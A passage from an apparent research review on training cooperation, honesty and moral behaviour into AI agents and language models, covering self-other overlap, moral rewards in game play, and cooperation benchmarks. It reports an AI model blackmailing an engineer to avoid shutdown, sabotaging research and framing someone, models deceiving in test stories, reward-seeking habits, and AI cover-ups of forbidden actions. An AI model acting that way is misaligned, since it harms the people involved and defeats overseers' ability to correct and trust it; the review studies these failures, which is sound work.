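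A researcher could test Byrnes's account against Carauleanu's by training overlap into several identical agents, then stopping that training and continuing with rewards that ignore other agents' outcomes, with different stakes for each agent. If Byrnes is right, an agent that learns values should lose its concern at a pace set by the learning rate, however small the stakes, whereas if Carauleanu is right, concern should persist when the stakes are low. The researcher should measure helping as well as internal activity, and should run the same test with GRPO. The results would settle the question only for artificial agents, since finding out whether human brains protect empathy would take neuroscience.

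### What spreads when training becomes more varied?

Gridworld agents usually train in a single world, whereas large models train on many kinds of task. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to become a reward-seeker, meaning one that habitually reasons about how to earn reward and acts accordingly. Apollo Research's later *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring training pressures like this one, which make traits more or less common.

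Simple arithmetic, much cruder than the essay's own model, shows why variety could matter. Suppose 1,000 training updates are divided among several environments. A local habit, such as passing food to whoever is behind the mesh, improves only through updates in its own environment. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards, also gets a tenth of the benefit of every update elsewhere.

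| Number of environments | Updates for each local habit | Effective updates for the general strategy, in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **10** | 100 | 190 |
| **100** | 10 | 109 |

As the training budget is split across more environments, the general habit and the local one both get less practice in each, but the local habit loses far more. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that widely applicable patterns of thought may prevail because training reinforces them in more circumstances.

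*Physics of RL* also sets out what the hypothesis depends on. In its model, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on a local habit, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, the local habit can dominate if the agent learns it quickly enough. As environments are added, reward-seeking tends to dominate, even if it was rare at the start. But this happens only if reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the local skills do.

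The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by one route doesn't help with the other route. A reader objected that generality does not define reward-seeking, since arithmetic also generalises well.

The direct evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model that its grader wanted one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, wanted another. The versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers, but we can't tell from one difference in outcome between two models whether variety was responsible.

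If the hypothesis is right, a helpful gridworld agent may not stay helpful when it is scaled up. In a grid where helping always earns points, "help your partner" and "do whatever earns points" lead to the same moves. Suppose the agent instead trains in 100 environments. Helping earns 1 point in 60 of them and loses 1 point in the other 40, where the agent could have earned a point by looking after itself. A consistent helper gets 20 points, and an agent that works out what each environment rewards gets 100. Training will favour the second agent, even though it stops helping when helping loses points, which is when moral behaviour is tested.

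Concern for others is also a general strategy, so training in varied environments could favour it just as it favours reward-seeking, provided that considerate behaviour earned reward in all 100 environments. Developers would have to make sure that no part of the training rewarded the model for disregarding someone, including the parts meant to teach programming or bargaining. Even then, a considerate model would earn the same reward as one that had worked out that consideration scores well. Which of the two emerged would depend a great deal on what the model was like when the training began.

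### What a large model knows before its first reward

The strongest reason to think large models could do better than gridworld agents is that reward can strengthen responses in which the model already uses moral ideas, instead of having to create those ideas from nothing. In Yoshida and Man's experiment, the agent with the food first passed it by accident, whereas a large model can already explain why a refused claim might be unfair to the claimant's children.

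The starting point matters because training can only reinforce what a model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motivations, a term it uses for high-level features that guide a model's behaviour rather than felt desires. In the food-sharing grid, an agent had no way to keep a promise to a stranger, but a large model may already consider a stranger's interests in some of its earliest responses in training.

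There is also evidence that developers can find character traits inside large models. *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* describes how Runjin Chen and colleagues averaged the activity of one layer while a model processed examples of a trait, such as "evil", to get a pattern they could monitor, strengthen or weaken. A method that acts on representations, like self-other overlap, has many more representations to act on in such a model than in a network of 16 units.

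How much of the head start survives reinforcement learning? The developers of a model called Beam compared its behaviour before and after. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the behaviour they saw after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, helped to predict its later behaviour, but reinforcement learning could change the frequencies dramatically. They predicted the changes better when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. In their equation, the log-odds of a behaviour change at a rate proportional to

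g × π × (1 − π)

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour and g is its advantage in score. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in half of all responses gains about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a similar tendency as "rich-get-richer".

A considerate model could therefore stay considerate even if a rare habit of reward-seeking scored somewhat better. The expression is 0.025 when π is 50% and g is 0.1, but only about 0.01 when π is 1% and g is 1. If consideration lowers reward, however, g is negative and consideration will decline, even in a model that starts out considerate. By this equation, the decline is fastest when half the responses show consideration.

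In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most large language models of the time "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what an average human would, though he thought it was close. He remained very worried about future models. If he is right about the current ones, much of the reason is probably human writing and character training, which gridworld agents lack.

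What a large model learned before reinforcement learning may keep gridworld results from carrying over to it, much as the second phase of metabolism did with animal results for aflatoxins. This can overturn discouraging results as well as encouraging ones. A large model may have picked up the habit of helping from people, so unlike Yoshida and Man's selfish possessors, it may help even when another's welfare doesn't affect its reward. Claude's early restraint in Guo and colleagues' orchard may be an example.

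## What happened when these methods were tried in language models?

Researchers can avoid some of the guesswork by testing a method directly on language models. In a single study, Carauleanu and colleagues trained self-other overlap into a small simulated agent and three language models, and checked whether deception fell in each.

### A guide that leads its follower astray

The small agent, coloured blue, moves around an open field with a red agent and two landmarks. One landmark is the goal and the other is a fake, and only blue knows which is which. Both agents earn reward for getting close to the goal, so red learns to follow blue. If red reaches the fake landmark, it gets stuck there.

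Blue's network has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The researchers trained two versions of blue. The honest version was rewarded only for approaching the goal, and it went straight there with red behind it. The deceptive version was also rewarded when red was near the fake landmark, and it led red there before going to the goal alone.

They then gave the deceptive version 10,000 more episodes of training, and went on rewarding it for deception. Whenever red was out of blue's view, the program did the following:

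1. It recorded the activity of blue's 128 hidden units. This was the "self" pattern.
2. It edited blue's observation so that red appeared to be in view, and recorded the activity again. This was the "other" pattern.
3. It adjusted the network to make the two patterns more alike, with a penalty if blue's movements strayed from those of the original deceptive agent in the same situation. The penalty was meant to preserve blue's other skills.

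Afterwards, blue behaved much more like the honest version than the deceptive one. Carauleanu and colleagues counted a move as deceptive if red was in view and blue headed for the fake landmark while the goal lay in a clearly different direction. Neither criterion for direction has an obviously right cut-off, so they repeated the count with many cut-offs, and the trained agent made fewer deceptive moves at most of them. They could also tell the original honest and deceptive versions apart by overlap alone, and they classified every agent correctly when they averaged the overlap over 500 episodes or more.

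In this experiment, though, "self" only means that red is out of view, so training for overlap teaches blue to act as if red weren't there. An agent that ignores red can't lead it into a trap, but it also can't wait for red or steer it away from a trap. Suppose a third version of blue were rewarded for bringing red safely to the goal, and learned to slow down when red fell behind. Its activity would change whenever red came into view, so it would have low overlap, like the deceiver, and overlap training would make it less helpful to red. Yoshida and Man's possessor with full empathy, by contrast, helped because it took notice of its partner.

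### Two thieves and an espresso machine

The language models were tested with a short story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob, and both want to steal an expensive object, such as a high-end espresso machine. Only the model knows that the machine is in the dining room and that the bedroom contains a plastic fork. Bob asks where the machine is, and the model's answer counts as deceptive if it points him to the bedroom.

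Carauleanu and colleagues trained the models on pairs of nearly identical unfinished sentences, without including this question or any correct answers to it. In one sentence, the model intends to steal the object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Training made the activity of one layer more similar for the two sentences. They did this five times for each model, with different random seeds, and the whole job took about 65 minutes on one processor. They then tested each trained model on 250 versions of the story with new rooms and objects.

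They also wrote two stories without a burglary. In Treasure Hunt, Bob asks for a hint about where the treasure is, and in Escape Room he asks where the key is. The table shows the share of deceptive answers. The figure after each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable numbers.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Burglar, before training** | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
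| **Burglar, with a request to be honest** | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| **Burglar, after training** | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| **Escape Room, before training** | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| **Escape Room, after training** | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| **Treasure Hunt, before training** | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| **Treasure Hunt, after training** | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

Asking the models to be honest barely reduced their deception, while an hour of training on sentence fragments removed most of it. The trained models kept most of their general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning scored out of 10, the smallest model's score barely changed and the other two lost less than half a point.

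The change could be narrow. Mistral had mostly stopped misleading a burglar, but in Treasure Hunt it still misled almost every fellow treasure hunter. The two larger models did far better. Their size might explain this, but the three models also belong to different families and had different training settings.

In October 2026, a LessWrong user asked in *WynnWillow's Shortform* (2026) whether there had been significant work on self-other overlap since mid-2024. Another user did a quick search and listed several later publications in Carauleanu's line of research. According to the title of one, a post from August 2026, the training reduces deception at scale "but generalization remains uneven". The list includes no replication by an unconnected group.

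### Is it the same mechanism at both sizes?

The formula is nearly the same in both experiments, but "self" and "other" mean different things. For blue, the difference is whether red is in view, while for the language models it is whether a sentence is about "you" or "Bob", who is part of the scenario either way. If a model comes to treat "recommend a room to Bob" like "recommend a room to yourself", it will name the dining room, because that is the room it would choose for itself. So overlap leads blue to disregard the other agent, but it may lead the language model to answer for Bob as it would for itself. Both changes reduce deception, but they are so different that success with the small agent gave little reason to expect success with the large models.

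It is also unclear how much overlap explains the language models' results. In Mistral and CalmeRys, the measured difference between representations of self and other fell by 27% and 47%. In Gemma, deceptive answers dropped by 90 percentage points, but the difference did not fall on the researchers' first measure. They then measured a different set of layers and found a fall of about 30%. As a control, they could have trained a model to represent "Alice" and "Bob" more alike, to see whether overlap with the self is what matters.

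The trained models gave some odd answers. One correctly told Bob to try the dining room, then added, "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." Another sent him to the playroom partly because a gaming PC was likely to be where people used it most. Neither explanation mentions honesty, though a model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer.

Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models had confused themselves with Bob. In another story, the model and Bob have each seen the same kind of object, but in different rooms, and a game-show host asks the model where Bob thinks the object is. After training, Mistral and Gemma always answered correctly, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time, so the models could still keep track of what Bob believed. Giving Bob a different goal would be more informative. If he wanted the plastic fork, an honest model would send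 him to the bedroom, while a model that answered for him as it would for itself would send him to the dining room.

None of these experiments tests the objection that ordinary reinforcement learning would undo the overlap. Blue received overlap training the whole time it was rewarded for deception, and the language models had no further training after their overlap training.

### Should anyone tell a burglar the truth?

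The story doesn't mention the espresso machine's owner. Telling Bob the truth helps him rob that person, while sending him to the fork at least slows him down. Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, but most people would make an exception in that case, and probably in Bob's as well.

The deceptive answer isn't admirable either, since in the story the model is protecting its own chance to steal the machine. A decent person in that house would refuse to answer or wake the owner. Two of the three models had instructions to reply only with the name of a room, which ruled out both responses.

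The test measures whether a model gives one listener accurate information when it has been told to aim for the opposite. This matters because people who rely on an AI model need it to be honest with them, and Carauleanu and colleagues present their method as a way to reduce deception. But the test doesn't measure moral behaviour, since a model would get a perfect score even if it helped every thief who asked.

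### Rewarding a model for following a rule

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote moral ideas into the reward. They trained a small language model, the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone defector got 4 while the other player got nothing. The model's prompt included a table of these payoffs and both players' moves from the previous round. The researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model couldn't rely on text about the prisoner's dilemma from its earlier training.

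They compared four rewards, training five models with each.

| Reward | How they calculated it | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Own points | To defect |
| **Deontological** (judging acts by rules) | Minus 3 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to break the rule, and to cooperate generally |
| **Utilitarian** (judging acts by total welfare) | Own points plus the partner's | To cooperate |
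| **Selfish and deontological** | Own points, minus 3 for breaking the rule | To cooperate about half the time, and to avoid breaking the rule |

The selfish models did badly even at earning points for themselves. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection soon earns only 1 point a round, while constant cooperation earns 3. The training probably credited each move only with the points from that round. If so, the models could not learn that their partner would retaliate.

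Tennant and colleagues also gave some models the selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second. These models ended up playing much like models given only the moral reward, so the later training could reverse the selfish behaviour.

They then tested the models in four other two-player games, with "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. The utilitarian models cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the two players earn the most in total by defecting, so they had not learned to maximise the total. In the prisoner's dilemma used in training, cooperating raises the total by 2 points whatever the partner does, from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 4 if it defects. A model could therefore earn the full reward in training by always cooperating, without using the payoffs.

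The deontological models followed their rule in all the games, usually defecting only after their partner had. This is better evidence of transfer, because they had to take the partner's last move into account. But the rule doesn't depend on payoffs either. In the game where defecting is best for both players, a model that follows the rule sometimes makes both of them worse off.

When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed, because the models had learned to choose by label. The other games used new labels, but this did not completely rule out the possibility that the models were following labels there too, since cooperation was again the option with the lower number. The models also tended to choose in the same pattern when unrelated prompts offered "action1" and "action2" with no payoffs. Tennant and colleagues consider those choices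 consistent with the values the models had learned, but a habit of picking certain labels would produce the same choices.

### Training on a moral formula

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave a much larger model, GPT-4o, worked examples instead of rewards. They made two versions of it. The selfish version learned from 400 examples in which a player maximises its own expected points. The moral version learned from 400 in which the player also asks how it would fare if its partner followed the same strategy. Economists call these two characters *homo economicus* and *homo moralis*. The moral player rates a strategy by

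(1 − κ) × own payoff against the partner it expects + κ × own payoff if the partner did the same

with κ set at 0.5. Take the usual prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that the player expects its partner to cooperate 28% of the time:

| | Against the expected partner | If the partner did the same | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.84 | 3 | 1.92 |
| **Defect** | 2.12 | 1 | 1.56 |

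The selfish player looks only at the first column and defects, while the moral player cooperates. *Homo moralis* follows a version of Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. It can do so without caring how its partner fares, because the calculation doesn't include the partner's points.

All the examples came from a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each example had different payoffs and ended with the full reasoning and the best strategy. Lu and colleagues then tested both new versions of GPT-4o on this game, two other economic games, questions about self-driving cars and setting prices. The two versions behaved differently from each other and from the original GPT-4o, which the researchers take as evidence that the preferences carried over to new settings.

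A stricter check is to work out what each formula recommends and compare it with what the model did.

| Version and situation | What the formula recommends | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish:** partner has cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defected every time |
| **Selfish:** partner has trusted it with money | Keep the money | Gave some back 55% of the time |
| **Selfish:** must accept 15 points or leave both players with 10 | Accept | Refused every time |
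| **Selfish:** buying a car in which it will ride with a coworker | Choose the car that protects its passengers | Strongly preferred the car that sacrifices them to save more people |
| **Moral:** must accept 15 points or leave both players with 10 | Accept | Refused 98% of the time |
| **Moral:** setting a price against a copy of itself | Charge more than a selfish seller | Charged less |

The selfish version followed its formula when it moved second in the game it had trained on, but often departed from it outside that game. Even in the training game, it made the mistake of always cooperating when it moved first. In one case, given its own stated prediction of its partner's behaviour, defecting would have earned it about 50 points on average instead of 27.5. Lu and colleagues suggest they included too many training examples in which cooperating first was the best move.

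The moral version responded sensibly to payoffs in the training game. When mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points, and exploiting a cooperator gave the exploiter 90 and the cooperator 10, it always cooperated if the first mover had cooperated. When mutual cooperation earned only 45 points each, it did so 32% of the time, compared with 90% for the original GPT-4o. The formula favours defecting in this second case because a player equally likely to move first or second would average 50 points, rather than 45, if everyone exploited the first mover's cooperation.

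The pricing experiment shows most clearly that a model can behave well without having learned the intended principle. Two copies of a model each ran a company and set prices for 300 rounds. The companies earn 44.6 between them if both charge 1.47, the price at which neither can gain by changing its price alone, and 67.5 if both charge 1.93. A company that asks "what if my rival did the same?" therefore has a reason to charge more than 1.47, which would be bad for its customers. When the instructions emphasised long-term profit, the moral copies charged 1.64 on average, the selfish copies 1.73 and the original model 1.84. When the instructions encouraged competition, they charged 1.44, 1.48 and 1.53 respectively. The moral version's lower prices are better for customers, but its formula doesn't explain them. Each average comes from only three runs.

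The questions about cars also show why a comparison with the original model matters. Lu and colleagues asked how willing each version would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a car that sacrifices its passengers to save more people. The moral version answered 67 if the other passenger was a coworker and 66 if it was a family member, which Lu and colleagues credit to its Kantian training. But the original GPT-4o answered 71 and 66, so the moral training had changed these answers little. The selfish version answered 88 and 20. The drop looks like concern for family, which its formula doesn't include, rather than for itself, since it would die in either case.

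### Teaching the reasons

Both teams trained on a single game, and the resulting behaviour partly depended on that game. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the same problem with much more varied material, while trying to fix a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional workplaces where the model could send messages and use other tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Across the three tests, it did so 22% of the time.

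The researchers first trained on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists the temptation. They then used examples in which it also explains its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
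|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 22% |
| **Assistant resists** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **Assistant resists and gives ethical reasons** | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| **Assistant advises a person** | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, although the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for that conduct made a large difference. Training on conversations in which the assistant gave advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the assistant had no tools and nothing to lose in these conversations.

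The tests could not show whether the models had improved more generally, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such dilemmas and Claude Opus 4.5 had not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The training therefore made Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score a less reliable guide to its general behaviour.

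The quality of the advice mattered much more than the subject of the conversations. A Claude model wrote an answer to each person's problem, then compared it with Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave and why. It then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, misbehaviour in the tests rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no training.

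In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of training on the constitution documents also survived later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, because reward could wear away a model's good habits, but the later training used tasks meant to make the model harmless, whereas blue was still earning reward for deceiving red. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

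These tests measure moral behaviour more directly than the burglar story does, because the engineer can do nothing for the model, and treating him decently means giving up the goal the model was told to pursue. However, he is still a fictional character in a scenario written to elicit bad behaviour.

Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, listed recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. He wrote that his team's methods, which look inside a model's network, were increasingly needed to understand such behaviour and to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. This does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, because even the better kinds can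 leave many situations uncovered.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more success with narrower faults. AI agents invented training methods for ten of these, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. That probably helped, since a trick that works on one benchmark is less likely to work on all of them. In Tennant and colleagues' training game, by contrast, a model could earn the full utilitarian reward by always cooperating.

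## Does cooperation in games predict what language models do elsewhere?

Tennant and colleagues found that what a model learned in one two-player game could carry over to others. But people mostly use language models for work such as analysing data or buying supplies. Game results would be far more useful if they predicted how a model behaves when doing that work.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested this with 41 open models, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. Copies of each model played six economic games and then worked together on scientific projects.

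### Six games and a research project

One of the games, Weakest-Link, resembles a convoy that can go only as fast as its slowest ship. Ten players, in two groups of five, each choose an effort from 0 to 10. A player's payoff is

2 × lowest effort among all ten players − own effort

If all ten players choose 10, they get 10 points each. If one chooses 3 instead, that player gets 3 points and the other nine get −4 each. A player who expects everyone else to choose 10 has no reason to choose less, so the game tests whether players rely on one another, but not whether they will give anything up.

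In the common-pool game, a player earns less by showing restraint. The ten players share 100 tokens, and each can take up to 10. The experimenters triple whatever is left and divide it equally. By taking one more token, a player gains 1 and loses 0.3 from its share of the remainder, while the other nine lose 2.7 between them. If everyone takes 10 tokens, they each end up with 10, compared with 30 each if nobody takes any.

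Models came close to the best outcome for the group in 64% of Weakest-Link games, but in only 0.5% of common-pool games.

For the scientific projects, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence, each building on the earlier teams' work. One project was to find faults in sensor data, and another was to work out which patients respond to a treatment. The teams shared one budget, and if it ran out, the report stayed unfinished. Kumar and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they knew the right answers. A separate language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and quality, where quality meant features such as specific numbers and statistical tests.

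The table shows how much a model's scores tended to differ when its game measure was one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly typical difference between models. The estimates control for model size and results on three standard benchmarks.

| Game measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest-Link:** effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| **Common pool:** tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | No clear effect |
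| **Common pool with fines:** tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| **Public goods:** tokens given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| **Collective risk:** tokens given to avert a disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| **O-Ring:** units withdrawn for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Game play was related to the scores, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the games "robustly predict" performance, but more cooperative models did not reliably write better reports. The first four games, where it is obvious which way of playing is more cooperative, give eleven clear associations. Cooperative play went with a better score in four of them and a worse score in seven.

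O-Ring is the only game whose measure correlates in the same direction with all three scores, but that measure is hard to interpret. Players withdraw units from a shared pool, losing 1 point per unit, and use them to do their part of the team's work. If either team produces too little, nobody gets the 20-point reward. The best outcome is for all ten players to withdraw 6 units and earn 14 points each. If they all withdraw 5, both teams fail and everyone loses 5 points. If they all withdraw 10, both teams succeed, but each player earns only 10 points. A low average withdrawal could therefore mean thrift or free-riding. In their summary, Kumar and colleagues credit better reports to models that "invest in multiplicative team production", but players invest by withdrawing units, and models that withdrew more wrote worse reports.

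The estimates are also less certain than they look. They come from 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but a model's game measures are the same in all of its combinations, so there are only 41 cases to compare. The statistical formula doesn't account for other lasting differences between models, which probably makes the published margins of error too narrow. The two common-pool measures are also so similar that their effects are hard to separate, which may be why their estimates for quality are so large and have opposite signs. Kumar and colleagues describe the link as a "predictive association" and do not claim that cooperativeness causes good reports.

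Better play in the games did not always come with better research. Models played slightly closer to the group's best outcome when told to consider what the other players were thinking. Similar instructions in the scientific projects made reports slightly more complete but did not improve their accuracy or quality.

Even if games predicted teamwork perfectly, they would not show whether a model behaves morally, because a team committing fraud also needs members who do their part and stay within the budget. The agents in these projects had a common goal, and their work affected nobody outside the team.

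### From 1.5% to 71.5%

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the prisoner's dilemma and games like it, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

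Models from the same company could differ almost as much. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's decline is about eightfold between the Mini models. Affonso calls it 33-fold because he compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. All three companies have since released newer models, and because the rates changed so much between generations, these results are a poor guide to how the new ones play.

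The models with the highest and lowest rates also faced different sets of opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as scripted opponents. Nine leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted opponents, once per opponent in each game.

How often a model cooperates can depend heavily on its partner. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds with a partner that cooperates nine times out of ten, and in about 13% of rounds with one that cooperates one time in ten. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2% and 1%, so it would hardly cooperate with either partner, and the gap between the two models would be much larger with the more cooperative one.

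### The last round

Affonso's players knew how many rounds they would play, usually ten. Even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate until the last round, when its partner can no longer respond. The last round therefore separates models that cooperate for later rewards from models that cooperate without them. Many real dealings also have no later round, such as a shop's sale to a tourist who will never come back.

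Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games in each of the first nine rounds, but in no games in the tenth. This pattern is close to the best selfish strategy against a partner that retaliates. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for Claude, something it pursues for its own sake, but accepts that Claude may not have worked out what the last round implies. A third possibility is that Anthropic's training rewarded answers that sounded cooperative. Habits from that training would persist in the last round, even though the partner can no longer respond. Claude's behaviour in that round is evidence that it was not cooperating only to get something back, but it doesn't show concern for the partner.

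de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, ran a longer version of the prisoner's dilemma, with 20 rounds. The scripted partners had a good, bad or unknown reputation and showed a facial expression after each round. Some played generously, while others tried to exploit the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had almost the same cooperation rates overall, at 57%, 54% and 52%. Yet in the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and if the reputation was bad, the partner's facial expressions made a difference.

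A buyer comparing only the overall rates would have thought these three models interchangeable. The results for Gemini also differ from Affonso's, in which Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round. One likely reason is that de Melo and colleagues gave the model information about its partner's character, and Affonso did not.

### Are more capable models less cooperative?

Several researchers have asked whether models become more selfish as they get better at reasoning. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Players could choose to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally, so if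 all seven players were in the same group, a player got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, contributed less on average than any of the others. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens a round and its o1-preview 9.2, compared with 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. o1-mini's explanation in one round was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

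*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation when helping required no sacrifice. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had tasks that required pieces held by others. An agent could send a copy of a piece for free and keep the original. The researchers instructed all the agents to maximise the group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks for what it needs and always shares, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

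Kumar and colleagues found the opposite for size. In their games, a tenfold increase in model size brought play about 0.06 closer to the group's best outcome, on a scale from 0 (the best outcome) to 1 (the selfish outcome). They found no clear difference between reasoning models and other models.

The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Kumar and colleagues | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues |
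|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 41 open models | Four ordinary models and three reasoning models, one at three settings | Eight models from four companies |
| **Measure of capability** | Size, and whether the model reasons at length | Whether the model reasons at length | Users' ratings of the models |
| **Cost of helping** | Yes, in most games | Yes | None |
| **Instructions** | The rules, sometimes with a hint about what is best for the group | The rules, with no goal | Maximise the group's revenue |
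| **Finding** | Larger models cooperate more | Reasoning models cooperate less | No link with capability |

All the reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested came from OpenAI. OpenAI's two non-reasoning models contributed more than any of them, so the developer alone does not explain the gap, but the way OpenAI trained its reasoning models might. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Contrary to the overall pattern, the reasoning model o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, averaging 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at the medium and 12.6 at the high. However, the researchers ran the high setting only once, and some agents in that run contributed almost nothing.

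Kumar and colleagues make a fairer comparison, because many of their reasoning models are closely related to models that do not reason at length. But their estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect. Reasoning models could still be 0.11 further from the group's best outcome, nearly twice the effect of a tenfold increase in size.

Size may matter in their games because the smallest models do not understand the rules. The "harmony game", which de Melo and colleagues used as a check, shows how this could happen. Cooperating in this game earns a player more whatever its partner does, so even a selfish player should cooperate. Three older models did so only about 60% of the time, while their successors always did. The instructions may also have favoured models that read carefully, since Kumar and colleagues told players in Weakest-Link that the best outcome for everyone was for all of them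 to choose 10.

Yadav and colleagues tested eight models, too few to settle the question in their paper's title. The correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, but the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

The most likely explanation is that capability helps a model predict the results of cooperation and defection, and that training affects which it chooses. Cooperation could then increase with capability in one company's models and decrease in another's.

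### Unwilling or unable?

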